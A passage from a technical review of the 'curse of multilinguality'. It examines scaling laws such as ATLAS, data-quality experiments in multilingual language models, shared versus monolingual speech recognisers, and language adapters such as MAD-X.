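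A language that helps another does not necessarily get help in return. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of $-0.11$. The two scores were similar for pairs that share a family and a script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, but very different for others, such as Chinese and Farsi or Russian and Vietnamese.

Most of these scores are estimates. The team trained bilingual models only for pairs of ten languages, including English, Chinese and Hindi. For the full table of 38 languages, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in all the others. They then used a statistical model to convert these changes into transfer scores. It explained 85% of the variation in pairs with known scores, but the ten languages in those pairs all have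 a lot of text, and the method may work less well for Pashto or Urdu. The table's 1,444 entries also come from only 38 training runs, so they are far from independent, and the paper's very low p-values for the effects of script and language family are probably too low.

Longpre and colleagues think a shared script helps because the languages then have more tokens in common. The results of *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* are consistent with this, since pixel models have no tokens and a shared script did not reduce the harm in them.

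Scores improved with model size and worsened with longer training. In larger models, the scores of languages that interfered with each other were closer to zero, and the scores of languages that helped each other were slightly higher. This again fits the idea that capacity becomes the limit once a model has seen a lot of text.

### Weighting the text of other languages

The law with $K$ in it ignores which languages are in the mixture. Longpre and colleagues therefore fitted another law, the one they actually named ATLAS, which replaces the amount of target-language text with an effective amount:

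$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the amount of text in the target language, the $D_i$ are the amounts in three other languages that often appear with it in training, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the amount of everything else. Each weight $\tau$ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. At 0.5, two such tokens would count as one in the target language. The function $S$ counts the first pass over a text in full and each further pass for less, so the total levels off.

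The team tested this law on language mixtures that were not used to fit it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the law scored 0.82 with separate weights for the three languages and 0.66 with a single weight for all other languages. Knowing which other languages are in the mixture therefore helps a good deal in predicting the loss in a particular language. But this law has no term for the number of languages, so neither law describes both the harm of adding a language and the benefit of adding a well-chosen one.

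### The least room that languages need

The *ATLAS* exponents imply that a model for 50 languages needs about 2.6 times as many parameters as a monolingual one. A theorem published by Bafna and colleagues in August 2026 suggests that little of this growth is needed just to keep the languages distinct. The theorem is based on the construction described earlier, in which each text's vector consists of a meaning part and a language tag.

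Bafna and colleagues use the term "perfect multilinguality" for a space that meets their two conditions, on the order of similarity within each language and on the closeness of translations. Let $z_c$ be the vector for meaning $c$ in the reference space, and $x_{c,\ell}$ the vector for the same meaning in language $\ell$ in the multilingual space. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The second condition is then, for any different meaning $c'$ and any languages $\ell$, $m$ and $n$:

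$$\cos(x_{c,\ell},\,x_{c,m}) > \cos(x_{c,\ell},\,x_{c',n})$$

A space could meet both conditions trivially by giving all translations of a sentence the same vector. To keep languages distinguishable, Bafna and colleagues also require a minimum angle between any two vectors.

Let every tag $u_\ell$ have length 1, like the meaning vectors. If the two parts occupy separate dimensions, the similarity of two texts is simply an average:

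$$\cos(x_{c,\ell},\,x_{d,m}) = \frac{\cos(z_c,z_d) + \cos(u_\ell,u_m)}{2}$$

The first condition holds because the second cosine is always 1 within a language. For a translation, the first cosine is 1. Suppose that texts with different meanings never have a similarity above 0.9 in the reference space. A text with a different meaning can then score at most $(0.9+1)/2$, or 0.95. A translation always scores higher than this if the tags of any two languages have a similarity above 0.9. That similarity must also stay below some limit, say 0.99, so that the tags remain distinguishable.

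We can now count how many tags fit between these limits. All the tags must lie within one region of a sphere, and each needs a small patch around it that contains no other tag. The size of the region relative to a patch grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the number of tags that fit. The number of dimensions needed for $K$ languages is therefore proportional to $\log K$. No other arrangement could do fundamentally better, because the $K$ translations of a single sentence must also be a minimum distance apart, and the number of such points that fit on a sphere grows only exponentially with the number of dimensions.

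To fit tags for 7,000 languages into 30 dimensions, Bafna and colleagues use one dimension to give all tags a large common part and choose the rest of each tag at random in the other 29. The chance that a given pair of tags breaks the limits is about 3 in 100 million. There are 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break them is about 0.82. Since this is less than 1, at least one arrangement must have no such pairs.

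Widening a 768-dimensional model by 30 dimensions would add about 8% to the parameters in its layers, by the formula used earlier for XLM-R. *ATLAS* calls for 160% more parameters for just 50 languages, so nearly all of the increase must serve some purpose other than telling languages apart.

The theorem leaves out most of what could require a larger model as languages are added. A network has to learn each language's words and grammar from a limited amount of text, and its vocabulary takes up parameters. A model that writes text must also choose words, put them in the right order, and store facts, some of which may appear in its training text in only one language. Any of these demands could grow faster than the logarithm of the number of languages.

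Trained models also use their dimensions much less economically than the construction in the proof. Bafna and colleagues compared their own four-layer models with that construction, in a setting where the quality of the space held up as languages were added. The differences between languages still spread over more and more dimensions, up to about half of those available. These dimensions also overlapped heavily with the ones that carried meaning, while the construction keeps the two separate.

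## Experiments that blame poor data rather than model size

The *ATLAS* law accounts for the number of languages and tokens but not for the quality of the text. Developers usually add the largest languages first, so each new language tends to have less text than the last, and often worse text, with more boilerplate and mislabelled pages. Performance could therefore fall with each added language even if the model has spare capacity.

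Several research teams think poor data explains much of the curse of multilinguality. Some earlier results support them, since training on less text in a language, or on repeated text, can also lower performance even when a model has enough parameters. If such problems are the main cause, languages with enough good text should be able to share a model with little loss in performance.

### From 25 languages to 400

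Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in FineWeb2, either in natural proportions or at a sampling temperature of 3.3. English therefore had the same exposure, vocabulary and share of the updates in every model, and only the mix of other languages changed.

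| Other languages | Text in the 25 largest, natural | English loss | English tests | Text in the 25 largest, $T=3.3$ | English loss | English tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60B | 2.678 | 50.1 | 60B | 2.675 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 56B | 2.678 | 49.4 | 40B | 2.681 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 55B | 2.682 | 49.3 | 31B | 2.687 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 55B | 2.680 | 49.1 | 25B | 2.696 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 55B | 2.678 | 49.6 | 22B | 2.707 | 42.1 |

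The test scores are average percentages, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

When the languages kept their natural proportions, English did not get worse, and Foroutan and colleagues report no significant curse of multilinguality at this scale. But this was a mild test. The 375 languages added after the first 25 had only about 5 billion tokens between them, or 14 million each on average, giving the model little to learn. The total amount of non-English text also stayed the same, and Shaham and colleagues had already found that the number of languages then hardly matters, at least when the language being tested has plenty of text.

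At the higher temperature, the 375 languages got 38 billion tokens, and the loss in English rose with each increase in the number of languages. The total rise was 0.032, or about 3% in perplexity. The average score on nine tests fell by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. But on the test of whether two sentences mean the same, the models' scores varied between 44% and 56%, which is consistent with guessing. Without that test, the average falls further, from 42.9 to 40.4, and seven of the other eight scores are lower with 400 languages than with 25.

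The two halves of the table are hard to compare. With 25 languages, the English loss is almost the same under both kinds of sampling, yet the test scores differ by 7 points. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that natural proportions help English by including more German and French, but any such help should have lowered the loss too. Something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

In another version of the experiment on the other languages, the existing languages kept all their text each time new ones joined. With text in natural proportions, the existing languages' loss stayed level. At the higher temperature it still rose, though less than when their text shrank. The higher-temperature runs also had more training in total, which could have hidden some of the harm. Judging by the paper's token counts, they used between about 115 and 150 billion tokens, although a caption gives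 90 billion. The runs in natural proportions stayed close to 100 billion.

### Noise and limited capacity

Foroutan and colleagues propose a different explanation for each kind of sampling. For natural proportions, they describe a "curse of capacity", meaning that a model can absorb only so much text, and beyond that point more text helps little or even hurts, whatever its language. For the higher temperature, they describe a "curse of data quality", because oversampling gives more weight to small, noisy collections. The two could easily combine, since a model adjusts its parameters to predict whatever text it trains on, and noisy text may use up capacity that could have gone to better text.

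But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the team did not compare clean and noisy text in the same small languages. A higher temperature also repeats small collections more often and leaves less room for languages related to English. When the team trained models on 1,834 languages, not including English, the loss on English text fell when the 25 largest languages got a larger share of the training and rose when small languages got more. This suggests that performance on English can get worse just because the model sees less German and French.

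Foroutan and colleagues also accept that capacity is a cause. They introduced languages in stages, for example with English alone for the first quarter of training. Each time they added languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily. The non-English languages ended with about the same loss under every schedule, and English did better only under schedules that gave it more text. The team concludes that interference is a basic consequence of fixed capacity and that a better order of training cannot remove it.

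### Two languages with equally good text

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, varied the quality of the text directly. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English, French or an equal mixture of the two, each with about 200 billion tokens in total. On lightly filtered web text from mC4, the English-only model averaged 56.3% on six English science and common-sense tests, and the bilingual model 53.5%. In French, the bilingual model did slightly better than the French-only model, with 49.6% against 49.0%. Replacing French with German gave almost the same results.

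The team then used English web pages selected for their educational value and French translations of those pages, so that the two languages had text of similar quality. The bilingual model now scored within 1% of the English-only model. When one language had good text and the other poor text, English scores dropped by about 2%. That average includes models trained on the poor English text, so it overstates how much poor French text harms English.

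The result is harder to interpret because the bilingual model always saw half as much English as its baseline. Even with good text in both languages, it was still 2 to 2.5% behind after 30,000 training steps, and the gap was below 1% only after 200,000. Seeing less English could by itself produce this pattern, since additional text helps less the longer a model trains. The English-only model also went over its good text almost four times, compared with less than twice for the mC4 text, so it had less new material to learn from. This probably explains only part of the narrowing, because up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text.

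The best evidence for the data explanation is that a bilingual model came within 1% of its baseline on half as much English, so it can't have lost much by sharing its parameters. Translation may make sharing unusually easy, though, since each fact on a French page also appears in the English original. When Seto and colleagues used educational text in English and Chinese from separate sources, plus translations in both directions, the bilingual model was about 1% behind on a test of Chinese knowledge.

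### Cleaning one language at a time

In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) attribute the curse of multilinguality to "correctable deficiencies in the training data". They work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Their controlled experiments paired English with each of 13 other languages, from Spanish and Russian to Hindi and Bengali. For each pair, they trained models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in each language. In one version, neither language went through the company's curation, which filters text and adds machine-written rephrasings. In the second, only the English half did, and in the third, both halves did. (The "uncurated" text came from public collections whose makers had already filtered it heavily.)

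Curating only the English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9% of the original score. Scores rose in every language except Bengali, and languages similar to English tended to gain more. Curating the text in both languages raised scores by 16.9%, so most of the improvement came from better text in the other language.

The effect on English is more relevant to the curse. With the English text already curated, curating the other language's half raised English scores in 12 of the 13 pairs, by an average of 1.2% (0.6 points on a score of 50). This is a fairly direct measure of how much the quality of one language's text affects performance in another, and it shows a small effect. Some of the gain may come from positive transfer from better text, as well as from the removal of harmful noise.

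None of these experiments included a monolingual model, which better text would presumably improve too. If curation raised an English-only model's score from 50 to 55 and a bilingual model's from 48 to 53, the bilingual model would still be 2 points behind. The results show that cleaning is worthwhile, but not that it removes the curse of multilinguality.

The same team also trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with less than 8% of the text in the 13 languages. These models matched or beat several public models that had used 4 to 10 times as much computation. The comparison doesn't show how much a language loses by sharing a model, because the models differ in too many ways.

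### The same documents in four languages

Translation offers another way to control for quality. In *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) translated about 54 million English documents into French, German and Spanish. They used the collection to train CuatroLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for all four languages, and compared it with models for one, two and three of them. Each model trained on 515 billion tokens in total. The exposure figures below are calculated from the size of each language's collection.

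| Languages | English tokens | Passes over the English text | English score | French score | German score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 515B | 8.1 | 54.56 | | |
| + French | 234B | 3.7 | 54.86 | 39.80 | |
| + German | 153B | 2.4 | 54.39 | 38.59 | 37.09 |
| + Spanish | 114B | 1.8 | 54.58 | 38.53 | 37.58 |

Performance in English stayed about the same even though the models' exposure to it fell by more than three quarters, and Wang and colleagues found no significant sign of the curse of multilinguality. The models were small for their data, with nearly 400 training tokens per parameter, so a shortage of capacity should be easiest to see in them.

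However, much of the English-only model's training was on repeated text. The multilingual models were also trained repeatedly on the same content, but in more languages. If translations count as repeats, each of the four models was trained on each document seven or eight times. The added languages brought new words and grammar but almost no new facts, and many of the test questions are about science. On the ordinary web, French pages contain much that English pages do not, and learning it takes up some of a model's capacity.

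French performance fell by 1.2 points when German was added. Guessing would score about 31 on these tests, so the model lost roughly a seventh of its margin over guessing. The drop could come from less exposure to French, shared capacity or chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also has no French-only model, so it can't measure any earlier loss from combining French with English.

*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, by Linda Zeng and colleagues, reports a similar result for smaller models. The team used synthetic text and machine translation to create matched datasets pairing English with Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. The bilingual models did about as well in English as the monolingual ones, and also learned the second language. Again, translation kept the content similar across languages, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

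### Comparing ready-made Chinese models

*Curse of bilinguality* (Zhou and Matusevych, 2025) reports that English and Chinese have trouble sharing a model, which the data explanation would not predict, because both languages have plenty of text. The study compared four existing Chinese models with four English–Chinese ones on 55 tests of Chinese grammar. In most of these tests, a model is given pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and scores a point when it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The monolingual models were consistently better on 12 tests and the bilingual ones on 4, although the bilingual models were mostly larger. The other 39 tests showed no consistent difference.

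The count of 12 to 4 is less decisive than it looks. On nine of the 12 tests, "consistently" means that three of the four monolingual models beat all the bilingual ones. The fourth, PanGu, often scored zero. If all four models of one kind must beat all four of the other, the bilingual models win 4 tests and the monolingual ones 3. Six of the 12 tests also have no wrong answer. They measure a model's preference, for example between "she" and "he" where both are grammatical, rather than its accuracy.

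Zhou and Matusevych estimate that a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They treat the 55 tests as independent, but eight of the 12 monolingual wins concern pronouns, and a model that does well on one pronoun test is likely to do well on the others.

Even a clear win would not show that English did the harm, because the models come from different developers, who chose different text, sizes and training methods. The smallest, Chinese BERT, has 110 million parameters and often beats bilingual models more than 50 times its size. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, while most of the others read only from left to right, and this could matter more on a grammar test than whether a model was also trained on English. With only four models of each kind, such differences are unlikely to average out. Zhou and Matusevych acknowledge this and say that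 ideally the models being compared would differ only in their training languages.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* compared better-matched models, monolingual and multilingual ones from the same families, and still found that the multilingual ones did worse. But these models also differ in their training text, so poor data remains a possible cause.

### Can both explanations be right?

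Testing whether good data removes the disadvantage of sharing a model requires comparing a multilingual model with a monolingual one trained on the same amount of text in that language. None of the studies that attribute the disadvantage to poor data reports this comparison. Foroutan and colleagues had nearly suitable models in their experiment with 30 languages. They trained an English-only model on 100 billion tokens, and the training data for two of their multilingual models included 88 billion and 134 billion English tokens, but the paper doesn't compare these models.

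Two experiments described earlier did keep exposure equal, and both showed some harm. In von Rad and colleagues' billion-parameter models, adding a second language raised the loss in English by 2.6% on average. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, adding twelve languages lowered scores on the original four by 1 to 3 points.

Increases in loss of this size are easy to miss in benchmark scores. A 2.6% increase would take the English loss of Foroutan and colleagues' models from about 2.68 to 2.75. That is twice the rise they measured at the higher temperature, where the reported test average stayed within its margin of error. Similarly, in their experiment with 30 languages, the loss in the other languages rose when English took up more than about half of a fixed total of training data, but test scores in those languages did not fall. Small differences in loss may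 matter little in practice on these tests, but the lack of a significant drop in scores does not show that sharing does no harm.

Poor data is unlikely to be the whole cause. If it were, a larger model trained on the same text should lose about as much performance. Instead, the larger model in the pixel experiment more than made up the loss, and Dag and colleagues removed most of the penalty for 200 languages by adding experts.

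Foroutan and colleagues' findings are still compatible with a mild capacity effect. The *ATLAS* exponent of 0.11 implies that capacity matters only slightly more with each added language, and that transfer can offset this in a model large enough for its data. Foroutan and colleagues used 3 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens and, when they kept languages in their natural proportions, gave the added ones hardly any text. Chang and colleagues found much greater harm, but in models with at most 45 million parameters. Bad text, repetition and reduced exposure to each language can add to the harm at any model size, and probably account for much of it in models with billions of parameters.

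## One speech recogniser for fifteen languages

In most of the text experiments, some languages had little or poor data, which could explain part of the harm. In 2021, Google tested the trade-off on speech, with thousands of hours of transcribed recordings for each language. Scarce data is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy its shared model lost.

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Most of those below have an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

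$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the recogniser substitutes, leaves out and wrongly inserts, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation for characters.

### Sounds, spelling and word order

Languages have many sounds in common. English and French both have a "t", for example, though only English has the "th" of "think". *That Sounds Familiar* (2020) found that training data from other languages could greatly improve recognition even of sounds that occur in only one language.

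Sharing can also lead a model to confuse the sounds of different languages. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, tested two recognisers and a speech generator on sentences that switch between two languages. Compared with when they handled each part of the sentence separately, the models lost 32% to 79% of the sounds found in only one of the two languages, and far fewer of the sounds common to both. In one case, the English "r" in "right" came out as a French "r". The models estimate the language from the whole sentence and impose that language's sounds throughout.

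A recogniser has to learn spelling separately for each language, and some spelling systems are much harder than others. "Write", "right" and "rite" sound the same, so it needs the context to choose between them. Taguchi and Chiang (2024), in *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy*, fine-tuned the same model on 25 languages, with less than three hours of speech for each. In Chinese, it got 62.8% of characters wrong when it wrote in Chinese characters, but only 9.2% when it wrote in the Latin alphabet. Those rates aren't strictly comparable, because one Chinese character stands for several letters, but errors per second of speech also fell, from 2.65 to 1.01. The number of different sounds in a language had no significant effect on accuracy.

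A recogniser must also predict which words are likely to follow each other. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, reason that the decoder mainly does this, while the encoder may specialise in sound. Since grammar differs a lot between languages, the decoder should then be harder to share than the encoder, as Arivazhagan and colleagues had concluded for translation.

### Google's monolingual and multilingual models

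*Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2021) used 359,000 hours of speech from Google's Voice Search. It counted two varieties each of English (American and Indian), Spanish and Arabic as separate languages. The amount of data per language ranged from 7,600 hours for Malay to 53,500 for American English.

Sharing a model helps almost automatically when languages have much less data. In *Adapt-and-Adjust*, Winata, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained recognisers for eleven languages on 4 to 80 hours each. The average character error rate was 29.1% for monolingual models and 17.9% for a shared one. Even English, with 80 hours, improved from 22.6% to 20.1%. A language with 20,000 hours has less to gain from the others, so any harm from sharing should be easier to see.

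Li and colleagues' monolingual models had about 140 million parameters each. Their word error rates ranged from 4.6% for American English to 20.2% for Marathi. The multilingual models trained on all the languages in their natural proportions.

| Model | Parameters | Passes over the data | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 monolingual models | 140M each | up to 50 | 9.29% |
| Multilingual, with adapters | 220M | 21 | 9.43% |
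| Multilingual | 500M | 19 | 9.13% |
| Multilingual | 1B | 10 | 9.07% |
| Multilingual | 10B | 6 | 9.04% |

The smallest multilingual model had adapters, small blocks of parameters inside the encoder, with a separate set for each language. Without them it would have had 146 million parameters, so each language's set held about 5 million. The model therefore used about 151 million parameters to transcribe any one language, which makes it closer in size to a monolingual model than you would expect from its total parameter count.

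At that size, the shared model was slightly worse than the monolingual models, but at 500 million parameters it was slightly better. The larger models went over the data fewer times, so their better results did not come from seeing it more often.

However, the initial deficit was only 0.14 points. Switching the 500-million-parameter model to a different type of decoder raised its WER by almost as much, from 9.13% to 9.26%. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the deficit could be due to chance.

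The monolingual models also stayed at 140 million parameters each. As with Google's translation model, nobody knows how well larger ones would have done, though with so many hours of speech they would probably have done better. The comparison shows that one model of 500 million parameters can replace fifteen with a total of 2.1 billion, but not that sharing had become harmless.

In *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which covers 150 languages, recognition also generally improved with model size. For the 50 languages with the least data, the average WER fell from 59% to 45% when the model grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. That study has no monolingual baselines either, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from reduced competition between languages.

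### Russian, and seventeen more languages

Some languages still did worse in the large models than in monolingual ones, which the averages don't show. In the billion-parameter model, Russian had a WER of 6.3%, compared with 5.5% for the monolingual model. Russian made up only about 6% of the training examples. Li and colleagues raised its share to 40% and trained the same model for another 130,000 steps, which brought the Russian WER down to 5.1%.

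Fixing Russian's deficit therefore did not require a larger model. The average over all fifteen languages also fell, from 9.07% to 8.87%, a bigger improvement than came from enlarging the model from 500 million parameters to 10 billion. Russian accounts for less than half of that drop, so the other languages must have improved too, perhaps just from the extra training.

The billion-parameter model also had capacity for more languages. When Li and colleagues added 17 and continued training on all 32, the average WER for the original fifteen rose only from 9.07% to 9.15%, still below the monolingual average. One of the new languages, Filipino, had just 131 hours of speech. The team could not build a monolingual model for it because of overfitting, but the shared model reached a WER of 13.8%.

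### Extra size or separate parameters?

Adapters make a model larger and also give each language parameters of its own. To find out which of these helps, Li and colleagues compared four versions of the small multilingual model after 200,000 training steps:

| Version | Parameters | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters for each language | 220M | 10.38% |
| One adapter shared by all languages | not reported | 10.86% |
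| No adapters, only a language label | 146M | 10.93% |
| No adapters, only a language label, enlarged | 220M | 10.37% |

The label tells the model which language it is about to hear. It adds hardly any parameters.

The enlarged model had no adapters, yet it did as well as the one with separate adapters. The small model needed more parameters, but it made no difference to the average whether these belonged to particular languages or to all of them. Taken alone, the shared adapter's result would suggest that languages need their own parameters, which is how Li and colleagues initially read it.

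The shared adapter probably did badly because it was small. If it was the size of one language's adapter, the model had only about 151 million parameters, and its WER was close to that of the 146-million-parameter version. The model may also have had less information about which language it was processing, since selecting a language-specific adapter provides that information.

This is evidence for capacity dilution over interference. If conflicting updates were the main problem, 74 million parameters divided among separate adapters should have helped more than 74 million shared ones. But it isn't conclusive, because a larger shared network can also learn to separate languages, especially when its input includes a language label.

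The tie also suggests that the languages gained little from sharing the extra capacity. Divided equally, the 74 million shared parameters come to about 5 million per language, the size of one language's adapter. If most of what the added parameters learned had been useful in every language, the enlarged model should have done better than the model with adapters.

Separate adapters match the enlarged model while using about 151 million parameters for any one recording instead of 220 million, which slightly reduces the computation needed for transcription. Li and colleagues nevertheless continued with the label alone because it was simpler.

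All four results come from early in training, after about three and a half passes over the data. The version with adapters later improved from 10.38% to 9.43%, more than any difference in the table, so the ranking could have changed by the end of training.

Sharing the decoder was also at least as good as separating the languages. With 354 million parameters in total, a model with one decoder for all languages had a WER of 10.13% after 200,000 steps, and a model with five decoders for different language groups had 10.28%.

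Li and colleagues also tried different ways of enlarging a 500-million-parameter model to a billion. The extra parameters were generally slightly more useful in the encoder. The best version, with a deeper and wider encoder, had a WER of 10.05%, compared with 10.08% when both encoder and decoder grew and 10.15% to 10.48% when only the decoder did. Larger decoders fitted the training data better without improving as much on new recordings, a sign of overfitting. Singh and colleagues' reasoning would instead suggest that extra parameters are more useful in the decoder. Voice searches are usually short, so they may require little knowledge of grammar, and a recogniser for long conversations might benefit more from a larger decoder.

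### Fifty-one languages and the value of a label

A year before Google's study, Pratap, Sriram and colleagues (2020), in *Massively Multilingual ASR*, trained shared recognisers for 51 languages at Facebook. They had over 16,000 hours of speech from publicly shared videos, with between 100 and 1,100 hours per language. The monolingual baselines had about 150 million parameters, and the largest shared models had a billion. The table shows how much the WER of the billion-parameter models differed from the baselines, as a percentage of the baseline's WER:

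| Shared model | High-resource (over 600 hours) | Middle (300–500 hours) | Low-resource (100–150 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language label | 3.2% worse | 2.5% better | 20.9% better |
| With language label | 7.5% better | 12.1% better | 23.0% better |
| Six decoders for groups of languages | 9.1% better | 12.4% better | 28.8% better |

Without a label, the shared model showed the usual pattern of large gains for low-resource languages and small losses for high-resource ones, even though it was almost seven times as large as a baseline.

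But the loss disappeared when the model was given a label for the language being spoken. The label consists of only ten numbers per language, so it can't have made up for a shortage of parameters. Without a label, a shared model also has to identify the language, which a monolingual model never has to do. Some of what looks like the curse of multilinguality in speech therefore comes from this extra task.

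Accuracy can fall much further when a model covers many more languages. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) found that going from 61 languages to 1,107 in a fully shared model raised the character error rate on the same 61 languages by 5.1 points, mainly because the model confused languages with each other. Language-specific parameters prevented most of the increase.

Pratap and colleagues' six decoders did somewhat better than one, while Li and colleagues' five did slightly worse than one. The difference may be partly due to vocabulary, because each of Pratap's six decoders had 10,000 tokens for its own group of languages, whereas the single decoder had 10,000 for all 51. The single-decoder models also did not learn properly when training began on all the languages together, so Pratap's team had to introduce the languages one by one. The models with six decoders didn't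 need this, which suggests that separating the outputs reduced conflicts during training.

The baselines were again much smaller than the shared models, so these figures understate any harm from sharing relative to monolingual models of a billion parameters.

### Recent comparisons

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) made a better-controlled comparison. It fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR, an existing multilingual recogniser with 0.6 billion parameters, on 50 languages, first separately and then together, using the same clips and training recipe. The separate models' error rates were 2.8 points lower on average, and only 8 languages did better in the joint model.

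Part of the difference arose because each single-language model could stop training at its own best point. But after all ten passes, when neither kind of model had this advantage, separate fine-tuning was still ahead, at 15.9% against 18.3%. The seven languages with fewer than 500 clips also did better alone, which seems to contradict the large gains for low-resource languages in earlier studies. However, Qwen3-ASR had already been trained on many languages, so each separate copy already benefited from transfer. Joint fine-tuning could add little more, but it still made the languages compete for capacity.

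Results also depend on how closely the languages are related. In *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026), shared models for seven South African languages all outperformed the monolingual ones. Ndebele, Xhosa and Zulu, which are close relatives, gained more than the Sotho languages.

A finished product can cover many languages and still be good at English. The best system in the March 2026 English ranking of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covered 14 languages and had a word error rate (WER) of 5.42%. *Open ASR Leaderboard* also lists an English-only version of NVIDIA's Parakeet with a WER of 6.05% and a later version for 25 languages with 6.32%, both with 0.6 billion parameters. The products differ in training data and design, so even the two versions of Parakeet are not a controlled test.

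### A Greek–English recogniser that missed its targets

Languages can conflict even in a model that handles only two. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that the team's company, Kiefer, developed for telephone calls and meetings. The model had to meet nine targets, two of which proved incompatible in the team's experiments: a WER of at most 25.25% on Greek in noisy surroundings, and identifying English correctly at least 95% of the time without being told the language.

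The model needed about 1,500 training steps with a lot of noisy Greek speech to reach the Greek target, but after about 250 steps it no longer met the target for identifying English. With a different mix of data, it met the English target until about 1,250 steps, but its Greek word error rate stalled near 26%.

The company compares this to the curse of multilinguality and suggests that a larger model might avoid the trade-off. But its experiment varied the amount and mix of data, not the size of the model, and each result comes from a single run. The report shows a trade-off in this model but doesn't establish that limited capacity caused it. Another possible cause is that further training on noisy Greek biased the model too strongly towards Greek, which could happen at any model size.

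The kind of English in the mix mattered more than the amount. Adding 577 hours of noisy, overlapping speech from English meetings stopped the model from getting worse at noisy English, but adding 835 hours of clean studio English did not. The clean recordings were apparently too unlike the noisy Greek ones to counteract their effect.

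## Language modules built in before training and adapters added after it

Developers can reduce the competition between languages in a shared model by giving each language some parameters of its own. They can add an adapter for each language to a finished model, or build language modules into the network and train them with the shared parameters from the start. Either way, the model stores more parameters, but it processes a sentence with only the shared parameters and those for that sentence's language. If training on many languages damages the shared parameters, an adapter added afterward cannot prevent that damage.

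### Inside an adapter

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced adapters for text models, originally to teach a finished model new tasks rather than new languages. Inside each layer, the network represents every token as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and an adapter changes this vector in four steps:

1. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix $D$, which reduces it to $m$ numbers. This size $m$ is called the bottleneck and is usually much smaller than $d$.
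2. It applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero.
3. It multiplies the result by a second matrix $U$, which expands it to $d$ numbers again.
4. It adds this to the original vector.

$$\text{output} = x + U f(Dx)$$

Training adjusts the adapter and leaves almost everything else frozen. The adapter's matrices start close to zero, so at first they barely change the model's behavior. On nine English comprehension tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 and fine-tuning all the weights averaged 80.4, although each task's adapters added only 3.6% to the model's size.

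The two matrices contain $2dm$ parameters. With a width of 1,024 and a bottleneck of 64, each adapter has about 131,000, or 3.1 million for one adapter in each of 24 layers. (This leaves out about 26,000 bias terms. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer, which doubles the figure.) By the formula used earlier for XLM-R, the layers have about 302 million parameters, so each language adds about 1%. Adapters for a hundred languages would add 315 million stored parameters, more than the layers contain, but the model would use only 3.1 million of them on any one sentence.

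### Adding a language to a finished model

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, developed what became the standard way to add language adapters to a finished text model. Suppose a team wants to find people's names in Quechua text but has labelled examples only in English. With MAD-X, it would

- train one adapter on plain English text and another on plain Quechua text, using the same gap-filling exercise as in the model's original training;
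- put a task adapter on top of the English adapter, and train only the task adapter on the labelled English examples;
- replace the English adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

Adding a language to XLM-R Base takes about 7.4 million extra parameters. Some of these adjust the token vectors, because the shared vocabulary may not suit the new language well. A task adapter adds another 0.9 million.

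Pfeiffer and colleagues tested models on finding names in text in 16 languages, about half of which were absent from XLM-R's pretraining data, and used each language in turn as the source of labelled examples. Adapters raised the average score from 32.6 to 38.2, while fine-tuning all of XLM-R's weights on text in the target language instead raised it to 35.2.

Much of the improvement probably came from exposure to more text in each language, since each language adapter trained on such text for 250,000 steps. Moving from XLM-R Base to XLM-R Large, which has more than three times as many parameters in its layers, raised the score by only 2 points. For these languages, a lack of training text seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of capacity. On question answering in eleven high-resource languages, where the curse of multilinguality should matter more, MAD-X did about as well as XLM-R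 without language adapters.

### Modules from the start

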